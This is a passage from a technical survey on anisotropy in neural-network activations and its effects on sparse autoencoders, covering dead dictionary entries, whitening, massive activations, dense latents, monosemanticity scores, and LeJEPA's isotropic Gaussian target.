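The encoder then computes $W_{\text{enc}}Q^{\top}(Qx-Qb_{\text{dec}}) = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})$, as before, so $f$ is unchanged. All the usual sparsity rules depend only on $f$, so they give the same result. The reconstruction becomes $Q\hat{x}$, and its error has the same length. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Training might still end with a different SAE, because Adam's steps do depend on the axes.

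Centring also leaves the best SAE unchanged, because subtracting $\mu$ from $b_{\text{dec}}$ offsets subtracting it from the activations. But it changes where training starts, which matters a great deal.

Whitening can change the loss itself. If we measure the error on whitened activations, it becomes

$$\lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert^2 = \sum_j \frac{e_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $e_j$ is the original error along the $j$th principal axis and $\lambda_j$ is the variance there. An error of a given size then counts 1,000 times as much along an axis with a thousandth of the variance.

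### Why an offset leaves dictionary entries dead

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no entries were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The team traced most of the difference to the mean offset, which can determine before training begins which entries will die.

At that point, the biases are zero and each encoder row $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1. The value that entry $i$ computes before ReLU has two parts:

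$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{same for every token}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the token}}$$

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. An entry with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets about +10 from it on every token. This is more than the other coordinates can almost ever offset, so the entry is always active. An entry with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and is never active.

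In a space of $d$ dimensions, the constant part varies across entries like a Gaussian with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part has a typical standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens, the largest upward fluctuation an entry can expect is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26. An entry is dead if its constant part is too negative for even that fluctuation to lift it above zero:

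$$w_i\cdot\mu < -C\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing both sides by $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ cancels the number of dimensions and leaves only $\gamma$, the ratio of the mean's length to the spread:

$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

TopK SAEs have an additional problem when the offset is long, because nearly the same entries have the largest values on every token and the rest never rank high enough to be kept. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 entries, the SAE keeps only the top 0.8%, so the threshold rises from zero to $t_k = 2.42$ standard deviations of the constant part. The formula becomes $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, which is accurate when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

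| $\gamma$ | Entries never above zero | Entries never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | formula unreliable |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| no upper limit | approaches 50% | approaches 99.2% |

Only the length of the mean vector matters here. One coordinate fixed at 1,000 has the same effect as ten coordinates each fixed at 316. So the constant part of an outlier dimension harms an SAE only by making the mean vector longer, and using a rotation to spread it over other coordinates doesn't help.

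Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead entries before training in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.82 for entries never above zero and 0.89 for entries that never made the top $k$. The formula somewhat overestimates the share of dead entries when activations have heavy tails. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest fluctuation was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some entries that were dead according to the formula stayed alive.

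### Why training is slow to revive them

A dead entry gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can become active only if something else in the SAE changes. Entries that are above zero but too small for TopK to select recover fairly quickly, because the selected entries shrink after learning to rebuild the mean. On synthetic activations with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 training steps. Entries stuck below zero can't recover until the SAE's bias learns the mean.

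With $\gamma$ at 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. At 20, it had covered only about 90% after 2 million steps. At 30 or more, it had covered between 50% and 70% by then, and 75% to 90% of entries were still dead.

The bias learns slowly because the active entries learn to rebuild the mean first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct. They learn faster because an encoder weight's gradient is multiplied by the input and so grows with the offset, while the bias's gradient doesn't. When Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

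A common remedy for dead features is AuxK, an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE misses. It helps with moderate offsets, mainly by preventing more features from falling below zero during training. It can't help features already stuck below zero, because it also applies ReLU, which gives them no gradient.

Centring avoids the problem by initialising the bias to the mean. Before training, this reduced the share of dead entries from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Centred SAEs also captured more of 187 known biological concepts on ESM3. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 entries captured 73, a centred one of the same size captured 127, and a centred one with only 2,048 entries captured 100.

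A few extreme tokens can distort the mean, though. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of entries were dead before training when the activations weren't centred, and 89% were dead when the mean was subtracted. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, left none dead. The geometric median is much less sensitive to extreme tokens because it minimises distances, while the mean minimises squared distances.

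Offsets seem to do damage mostly in protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead entries on every language model they tested, even without centring, but those models had at most about 400 million parameters. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in two larger models, Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. That corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 10, at which the formula predicts that a third of entries would start out stuck below zero. Centring adds no computation when the model runs, so there is little reason to leave it out.

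### Uneven variance and the competition between entries

Centring doesn't help if a few directions hold nearly all the variance. An entry's value has variance $w_i^{\top}\Sigma w_i$, where $w_i$ is the entry's encoder weight vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The values of entries aligned with the dominant directions therefore vary far more than the rest, and TopK nearly always selects those entries.

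The genomic model Evo1 is an extreme case, with 99% of the variance in its activations along 4 of 4,096 directions. Centring reduced dead entries from 96% to 73% before training, and whitening reduced them to zero. To test whether uneven variance was the cause, Simon and colleagues evened it out to varying degrees, replacing each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$. Dead entries fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and disappeared at about 0.6, before the variances became equal at $\alpha = 1$. Scaling each coordinate separately only reduced dead entries to 49%, because it leaves the coordinates correlated.

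A milder form of the problem occurs in language models. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured effective rank, as a share of the number of dimensions, in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2 models. It was about 60% for what attention layers write to the residual stream, and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream itself. These figures look high next to the participation ratios of 10 or so reported earlier for small models, partly because the researchers computed effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which makes any spread look more even. They also left out activations of extreme length.

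In a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, layers with lower effective rank had more dead entries. Wang, Ge and colleagues say they haven't established the cause. The Evo1 experiment makes it likely that uneven variance is at least part of the cause, although Evo1's variance is far more concentrated than Llama's.

Their remedy changes the SAE, not the activations. It projects the random starting directions onto the subspace where the activations vary most, so that no entry starts in a direction with almost no variation. They also used SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only the weights with a nonzero gradient. In an SAE with a million entries, trained on attention outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the two changes together reduced dead entries from 87% to below 1%.

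At the largest sizes, the new starting directions without SparseAdam left more dead entries than AuxK did, yet the SAE reconstructed the activations better. Some of the entries that AuxK revives must therefore contribute very little, so a low count of dead entries doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. The method also failed on Evo1, where one direction dominates even within the chosen subspace.

### What whitening does to the features

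Whitening might improve a dictionary even when few entries are dead. Suppose there are as many features as dimensions, and that they vary independently with equal variance. If the columns of $A$ are the feature directions, then $\Sigma = AA^{\top}$, and after whitening

$$\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}A\big)\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}A\big)^{\top} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I .$$

Whitening puts the directions of uncorrelated features at right angles, however much they overlapped before. If the features are correlated, it can do the opposite, as in the earlier example where it moved two perpendicular features to 143 degrees apart. If there are more features than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles.

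In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU SAEs, which use the size penalty, and TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries and at several levels of sparsity. The table gives averages over all these settings.

| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
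| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can answer yes-or-no questions about a text from a single SAE entry. Its score rose by about 7% for both kinds of SAE. The next two rows cover tests in which researchers switch off selected entries. Spurious correlation removal tests whether this stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether it makes one category harder to recognize without doing the same to others. Both scores rose significantly for ReLU SAEs, but neither changed significantly for TopK.

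The 372% increase in targeted probe perturbation is from a score close to zero, so the absolute gain is small. On both of these tests, the whitened ReLU SAEs scored below the TopK SAEs without whitening. The clearest benefit is therefore the improvement in sparse probing.

Explained variance fell by about 5% in both cases, and replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly more than before. Sarawatula and Klindt apply the sparsity rule to the whitened activations, but compute the error after converting the reconstruction back to the original space. Their loss therefore doesn't give errors in low-variance directions the extra weight they would get in the whitened space.

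Whitening still changes the size penalty. If decoder directions have length 1 in the whitened space, an entry needs an activity of 1 to rebuild a value of 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10. Without whitening it would need 10, so the penalty falls to a tenth. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty becomes ten times as large. TopK has no size penalty, so whitening can affect only which entries rank highest and how training proceeds. This difference may be why the ReLU SAEs gained more. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest instead that ReLU SAEs benefit because they can spread a concept over several entries of different strengths, while TopK discards the weaker ones.

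They suspect that noise causes the loss in explained variance. Whitening multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, including any noise in it. The encoder then receives that noise at the same scale as everything else, and may use some of its limited active entries on it, even though reconstructing the noise barely reduces the error in the original space. If this is right, whitening only the directions with substantial variance should keep most of the benefit with a smaller loss in explained variance, but they did not test this.

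### When one direction dominates

Explained variance can also be misleading, as Delisle and Tan show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained TopK SAEs on ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, because of massive activations at a few tokens. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

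$$u_{\text{total}} = w_1\,u_1 + (1-w_1)\,u_{\text{rest}},$$

where each $u$ is the fraction of variance that the SAE fails to explain. The SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, which made $u_1$ close to zero and let a large $u_{\text{rest}}$ go unnoticed. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions.

The dominant direction also affected which entries looked important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points and ranked the entries by how much switching each one off worsened the model's predictions. In five of the models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 entries had no close match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen entries.

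This happens because TopK limits how many entries are active but not how large they are. An SAE can rebuild a value of 10 along the dominant direction with one aligned entry of size 10, or with two entries of size 10 tilted 60 degrees to either side, whose sideways parts cancel. Both solutions are exact, and which one training finds depends on the random start. Switching off one tilted entry leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the predictions and makes the removed entry seem important.

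A size penalty favours the aligned entry because its total size is 10 instead of 20. Adding this penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 entries with a match from 6% to 95% and barely changed sparsity or error. In ReLU SAEs, which already have this penalty, the share was at least 95% in all eight models tested.

Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top entries in the affected models then had a match. The error in the other directions fell in every model, by up to 34%. On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active entries for the dominant direction.

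Simon and colleagues found no lasting problem with dead entries on the language models they tested, but these results show that anisotropy can harm SAEs on language models in other ways. Centring doesn't prevent this harm, which occurred even though Delisle and Tan centred all their activations. The severity varies, and in two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction held 70% to 78% of the variance, the top entries were already highly reproducible.

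On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, about the same as the 38% achieved by removing that direction. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its ordinary level. It shrinks the dominant direction to the same size as the others, so even a small relative error there is large in the original space. Removing the dominant direction and storing its value separately is therefore safer when massive activations are the main problem.

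However, removing that direction changed probing accuracy on four text classification tasks by less than one point on average when the classifiers used 20 SAE entries. The probing gains from whitening therefore probably come from evening out the remaining directions, although Sarawatula and Klindt used a single entry, which is a harder test.

The same study suggests why two directions held 98% of the variance in the Qwen3-8B measurements but contained no information about a text's language. Delisle and Tan examined a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models and found that their error outside the dominant direction was around 100 times the reported total error. After they removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, the two errors were almost equal. A few massive activations can therefore produce nearly all of this apparent concentration of variance.

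### Entries that are active on most tokens

SAE entries are supposed to be rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens or more. A mean offset is one possible cause, since an untrained entry that points along the mean is active on every token. If all these entries were side effects of the offset, researchers could safely discard them.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues against this. The researchers took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its frequently active entries, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They set that subspace to zero in the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no frequently active entries. Removing an equally large set of rarely active entries did not have this effect.

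This shows that the entries reflect something in the activations and aren't random products of SAE training. It doesn't prove that the model uses them, because a constant offset that the model doesn't use would pass the same test.

Most SAE entries that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions, which helps explain why they are active so often. An entry's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is active on almost every token.

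Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified what several groups of these entries do:

- In early layers, some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others track its position in the whole text, at all depths.
- In middle layers, some seem to follow the current topic. For example, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on its search for a buyer, but in a different text the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.
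- Near the output, 21 entries raise or lower the scores of next words that begin with a particular letter.
- Some affect how confident the prediction is. Removing one such direction made the predictions more confident, but much less so when the researchers held RMSNorm's divisor fixed. This resembles the volume control that outlier dimensions may provide.

In most layers, one pair of dictionary entries mainly reconstructs the direction with the most variance. Delisle and Tan found exactly two entries closely aligned with that direction in their own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and these two recurred in every training run. They are probably the same kind of pair.

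An entry's frequent activity can also reflect the language of a text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for entries specific to one language and considers only those active on more than 10% of tokens in that language's texts.

Still, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequently active entries, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. The functions they identified all depend on values that vary from token to token. Centring preserves that variation, but deleting the highest-variance directions or penalizing frequent activity could remove it.

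### Scores that reward anisotropy

Anisotropy can also distort the scores that researchers use to judge SAE entries. The MonoSemanticity Score measures how closely the inputs that activate an entry resemble one another. A separate encoder model turns each input into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, weighted by how strongly each input activates the entry. If the encoder's vectors share an offset, even unrelated inputs have a high cosine similarity, which inflates the score.

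Filus and Pokuciński (2026) tested this on three image models in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP as the encoder, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. Whichever of the three models an SAE was trained on, its monosemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP as the encoder and lowest with DINOv3, so much of the difference in scores came from the encoder.

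The alternative score needs no encoder. It takes pairs of images that activate an entry and counts how many other SAE entries the two images have in common, as a share of all entries active for either one. An entry counts as active only if it exceeds its own average, so an entry that is always slightly active doesn't make every pair look similar. The two scores agreed best for DINOv3, the most isotropic encoder, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. Subtracting the encoder's average cosine from the original score, as Ethayarajh did for word vectors, might also correct much of the bias.

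Simon and colleagues used the MonoSemanticity Score, with CLIP as the encoder, to compare centred and ordinary SAEs on DINOv3. This score favours SAEs with fewer dead entries, because a dead entry scores zero while a living entry that responds to random images could score around 0.5. Part of the improvement from centring may therefore come only from having more living entries. Their count of biological concepts in ESM3 doesn't have this problem.

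Filus and Pokuciński studied only image models, but any score based on cosines between embeddings could have the same bias, including one for text.

### The dictionary is uneven too

The directions in a trained dictionary don't spread evenly through the space either. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, treated the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B as a cloud of points and measured its variance along each principal axis. The variances fell off roughly as a power law,

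$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-a},$$

with $a$ at 0.47 in layer 12 and about 0.25 in the first and last layers they report. In layer 12, the largest variance is thus nearly nine times the hundredth largest, compared with about three times at either end of the model. If the directions were random, the variances would be much more even.

The decline was steeper for the dictionary than for the activations. The activations can still be far from isotropic, because a single very large variance barely affects a slope fitted to 100 variances. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 78% of the variance in a middle layer of the same model.

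Some of the unevenness reflects how the features are organized. Li and colleagues found that entries active in the same documents tend to point in similar directions, and that those for code and mathematics form one large group. Whitening the decoder directions would partly erase such groups, for the same reason it can harm clustering in general.

Directions along which activations vary widely can also hide relationships between features. In the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2B, the differences between pairs of word vectors varied most along a direction that mainly reflected word length. This obscured the expected parallel between Austria and Vienna and Switzerland and Bern, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. The parallel became much clearer when Li and colleagues projected the vectors onto directions that best separated different kinds of relationship. However, they chose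 those directions using the known relationships, so some improvement was guaranteed.

The dictionaries may be uneven because the model's features really are concentrated in some directions, or because the SAE reduces its error most by placing more entries where the variance is high. One way to find out would be to train SAEs on whitened activations, convert their decoder directions back to the original space, and see whether the same groups appear.

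## How far isotropy can go before features become unfindable

SAEs still find features in whitened activations, and on some benchmarks they find better ones, so equal variance alone doesn't hide features. A stronger kind of isotropy would hide them from a search that uses only the activations. If activations had the same distribution in every direction, not just the same variance, no direction would stand out.

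### Two features with equal variance

Suppose two independent features lie along perpendicular axes. Each is active on 10% of tokens, and its strength when active is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, so its variance over all tokens is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Projecting onto a direction at angle $\theta$ from the first feature gives $y = f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta$, which has variance $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle. Whitening would therefore leave these variances unchanged.

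Kurtosis still depends on the angle. The average fourth power of each feature is 0.1 × 3 × 10² = 30, and for a mixture of the two

$$\text{kurtosis}(\theta) = 3 + 27\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta).$$

The last column of the table is the sum of the average absolute values along two perpendicular axes, the first at the given angle. An SAE's size penalty measures roughly this sum.

| Direction | Variance | Kurtosis | Average total size |
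|---|---|---|---|
| Along a feature | 1 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 22.5° away | 1 | 23.3 | 0.64 |
| 45° away | 1 | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| Any direction, if the data were Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 1.60 |

The size penalty is lowest along the features themselves, so it can pick them out even though the covariance matrix can't.

Features are harder to find by chance in higher dimensions. With 768 such features in 768 dimensions, a random direction mixes a little of each, and its kurtosis averages about 3.1, close to the Gaussian value of 3. Nearly every direction therefore looks Gaussian, except those close to a feature.

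Independent component analysis (ICA) is a classical method for finding such directions. It usually whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, often by making them as non-Gaussian as possible. A matrix that mixes $n$ features into $n$ coordinates has $n^2$ degrees of freedom. Whitening uses the covariance to fix $n(n+1)/2$ of these, or about half, and the remaining $n(n-1)/2$ describe the rotation.

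Sarawatula and Klindt simulated the benefit of whitening with two sparse features and a grid of all possible pairs of readout directions. The sparsest pairs were the ones that best matched the true features only after whitening. The simulation had as many dimensions as features, so it doesn't cover superposition.

Whitening also changes the measured angle between two features. Oskin cites a result by Park, Choe and Veitch that the geometry of concept directions is well defined only under a particular inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors. Replacing the ordinary product $u\cdot v$ with $u^{\top}Mv$ is the same as transforming both vectors by $M^{1/2}$ and then taking the ordinary product. For whitening, $M$ is $\Sigma^{-1}$. Whether two features are perpendicular therefore depends on $M$, and there is no special reason to judge this by the model's raw activations.

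### The Gaussian limit

The standard theorem of independent component analysis (ICA) gives the exact condition under which the search for features fails. Suppose the whitened activations are $z = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation and the entries of $s$ are independent features with unit variance.

- If at most one feature is Gaussian, the distribution of $z$ determines $Q$, except for the order and signs of its columns.
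- If two or more features are Gaussian, rotating those features among themselves leaves the distribution unchanged, so nothing in the data can tell them apart.

When every feature is Gaussian, the density of $z$ is

$$p(z) \propto e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2},$$

which depends only on the length of $z$. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, conclude that no criterion based on the distribution alone can separate the features. ICA is one such criterion, and sparse coding is another.

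Rotating the activations and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) together never changes the SAE's loss. If the activations are isotropic Gaussian, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so rotating the SAE alone doesn't change the loss either. Every good dictionary then has infinitely many equally good rotated versions, and the random initialization determines which one training finds.

This failure would be easy to miss. An SAE entry with a high threshold is rarely active on Gaussian data whatever its direction, so the dictionary could look sparse and reconstruct the activations reasonably well. Comparing the entries of several SAEs trained from different starting points would reveal it, because their directions would agree no better than those of randomly rotated dictionaries.

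Whitening alone can't bring real activations to the Gaussian limit. By a theorem of Cramér, a sum of independent quantities is Gaussian only if each one is Gaussian. Features that are usually zero are not Gaussian, so if they are independent, no number of them can add up to an exactly Gaussian activation, and a linear map such as whitening can't change that. As evidence of how little whitening changes, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that whitening the residual stream leaves the token probabilities the same once the output matrix is refitted. To reach the Gaussian limit, a model would have to learn different features, or features whose dependence on one another cancels out the heavy tails.

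Activations can come close enough to the limit to cause trouble, though, especially in superposition. If a feature accounts for a share $s$ of the variance along its own direction and the rest is an approximately Gaussian mixture of other features, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = s^2\,(K-3),$$

where $K$ is the feature's own kurtosis. For a feature active on 10% of tokens, with $K = 30$, a share of 10% gives an excess kurtosis of 0.27, and a share of 1% gives only 0.0027.

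With $N$ tokens, the sampling error in kurtosis is about $\sqrt{24/N}$. Detecting the weaker feature at three times that error would take about 30 million tokens, even if its direction were already known. A feature with the same 1% share that is active on only 1% of tokens has $K = 300$ and would take about 250,000. Rare features therefore remain detectable much closer to the limit than common ones, and more data makes weaker features detectable. Searching all directions at once takes more data than these estimates.

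### How close LeJEPA comes

Some researchers train networks towards the Gaussian limit. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors, called embeddings, to related views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph. With no other constraint, the network could meet this objective by giving every photograph the same vector. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents this with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian.

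SIGReg projects a batch of $N$ embeddings $z_i$ onto $K$ random unit vectors $a_k$ and compares each set of projections with a standard Gaussian:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} N\int w(t)\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,\mathrm{i}t\,a_k\cdot z_i}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2dt$$

The average inside the bars is the projections' characteristic function, which determines their whole distribution in the limit of many samples. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and the function $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. If the projections onto every direction are standard Gaussian, the embeddings are isotropic Gaussian too.

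Balestriero and LeCun justify this target by how it helps classifiers and other readouts trained later. If the variances $\lambda_k$ are unequal, a regularized linear readout has more bias on at least one task than it would with equal variances, and the weights of an unregularized readout vary more from one training set to another. They prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique optimum for readouts that average over nearby examples.

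The argument about weights is weaker than it looks. With $N$ examples, $d$ dimensions and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance of the weights is $(\sigma^2/N)\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, which is smallest when the variances $\lambda_k$ are equal. But the average variance of the predictions is $(\sigma^2/N)\sum_k \lambda_k/\lambda_k = \sigma^2 d/N$, which doesn't depend on the variances $\lambda_k$. The bias result covers only the worst case. Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from anisotropy.

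They also measured isotropy in an encoder with 64-dimensional embeddings, trained on a collection of small photographs. The participation ratio rose from 22.6 after 40 epochs to 40.0 after 200, or from about 0.34 to 0.62 on the IsoScore scale. Sampling error explains little of the gap from 64, because with 10,000 images it would lower a true value of 64 only to about 63.6. LeJEPA's embeddings are far more isotropic than those of the language models measured earlier, but still clearly short of the target.

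SIGReg misses the difference because its batches are small. For a batch confined to $r$ of $d$ dimensions, with equal variance in each of them, the variance measured along a random direction itself varies by

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

while sampling error alone contributes about $2/N$. With $d = 64$, $r = 48$ and $N = 256$, these are 0.010 and 0.008, so the signal is hardly larger than the noise. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches that used only 48 of the 64 dimensions, and all of them passed as isotropic. Of those that used only 32 dimensions, 90% passed. Adding more random directions didn't help, but larger batches did.

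A rough calculation suggests that SIGReg would overlook sparse features for the same reason. If the embeddings consisted of 256 independent features like those in the two-feature example, a random direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.3, which is also about the sampling error with 256 examples. The penalty could still push against the features slowly over many batches, but each batch would provide little signal.

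The other half of LeJEPA's objective also pulls the embeddings away from a Gaussian. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the part of the loss that brings views of the same image together is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the length of image $i$'s embedding and $D_i$ is how much the directions of its views differ. Training can lower this sum by giving ambiguous images shorter vectors. Das and Chaudhari found that embeddings were longest near the average direction of their class and got shorter further away, so length still carries some information about which directions matter.

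They then replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length, on direction and on any dependence between the two. On a 100-class set of photographs, a linear classifier was 78.9% accurate with SIGReg, 80.0% with all three penalties, and 81.0% without the penalty on dependence. In the smaller experiment, embeddings trained without that penalty had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 out of 64. So spreading the embeddings more evenly went along with better accuracy, but enforcing full symmetry removed some of the gain. The experiment used image classifiers and didn't test whether anyone could find features without labels.

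There is much less evidence for language. *AC-JEPA* (2026) applies SIGReg to molecules written as strings of characters, which are sequences but not natural language. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proposes adding SIGReg to a JEPA trained on text but leaves the experiment to future work. It predicts that the embeddings would stay well spread but transfer to other tasks much less well than BERT's. The paper points out that an encoder can satisfy SIGReg exactly and still produce embeddings that are impossible to predict from context.

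### What one can recover from a Gaussian representation

A Gaussian representation can contain all the right information but mix several variables in each coordinate. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove this in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* for an idealized case, where an unknown nonlinear process turns independent Gaussian variables $z$, such as an object's position and colour, into images. Each variable's values in two related views have correlation $\rho$. At the optimum of LeJEPA's objective, the embedding is $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

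The proof splits each embedding coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of its variance. The correlation between the two views is then

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3+\cdots \le \rho .$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function of the variables has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81. Maximizing agreement between the views therefore removes the nonlinear parts, but it can't remove the rotation, so a single coordinate may still mix position with colour.

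The result depends on the world's variables being Gaussian, and Klindt and colleagues prove that no other distribution gives the same guarantee within their class of worlds. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) considers variables that naturally lie on a sphere or a torus, such as viewing directions and joint angles, and warns that a target with the wrong geometry can force the encoder to distort them. Sparse features could be distorted in a similar way. By Cramér's theorem, an encoder can't keep independent sparse features along straight directions and also produce an exactly Gaussian output, so it would have to encode them along curves or make them depend on other information. Linear methods might then fail to find them even with labels.

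If the features do lie along straight directions, researchers can use labels to find them. Suppose a text is in French exactly when the first coordinate of an isotropic Gaussian activation is positive. The average French activation and the average non-French one then differ by about 1.6 standard deviations along that coordinate and by nothing along the others. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction, which no unsupervised search could have found. Researchers can also break the symmetry by changing one property of the input and seeing which way the activation moves, or by moving the activation and seeing how the output changes.

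Zheng and colleagues recover variables without labels or interventions by using the fact that different variables affect different parts of the observations. Suppose position affects the first two of four measurements and colour affects the other two. A table of which variable affects which measurement then has four nonzero entries. If we replace the two variables with 45-degree mixtures, each mixture affects all four measurements, so all eight entries are nonzero. Choosing the rotation with the fewest nonzero entries therefore recovers the original variables, apart from their order and signs.

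They prove that this works whenever no two variables affect exactly the same set of measurements, provided that effects don't cancel out by coincidence. The sets may overlap, and one may even contain another. In practice, the method whitens the embeddings and picks a number of anchor points. Around each anchor it fits a linear regression that predicts the observations from the embeddings, giving a matrix $B_a$. It then looks for the rotation $R$ that minimizes

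$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\lVert B_aR^{\top}\rVert_1 ,$$

where $m$ is the number of anchors. The sum of absolute values stands in for the count of nonzero entries, which is harder to optimize.

On image encoders trained from pixels, the method did as well as a rotation fitted with the true variables. ICA and two other methods that use only the embeddings left the variables almost as mixed as before. When two variables affected exactly the same measurements, the method found the plane they shared but couldn't separate them within it, as the theory predicts. *SplitJEPA* (2026) instead uses varied pairs of observations to separate variables that stay the same within a pair from those that change.

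Zheng and colleagues tested only simulated or rendered data, and their theory assumes Gaussian variables. ICA failed in that setting, but it might still work on a LeJEPA encoder for natural photographs, because those embeddings are not Gaussian. The researchers didn't test language models, but one could try the same idea on them by choosing the rotation in which each direction affects the fewest next-token scores. A language model's weights also provide clues to its features, because each MLP neuron reads from a particular direction in the residual stream, however symmetric the activations are.

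### Clusters and linear classifiers

Mickus and colleagues argue that isotropy conflicts with linear classification as well as with clusters. A linear classifier scores each class by the dot product between the activation and a vector for that class. If training can move the activations freely, it can lower the loss by pulling every member of a class towards that class's vector and away from the others, until, in the extreme case, each class shrinks to a point.

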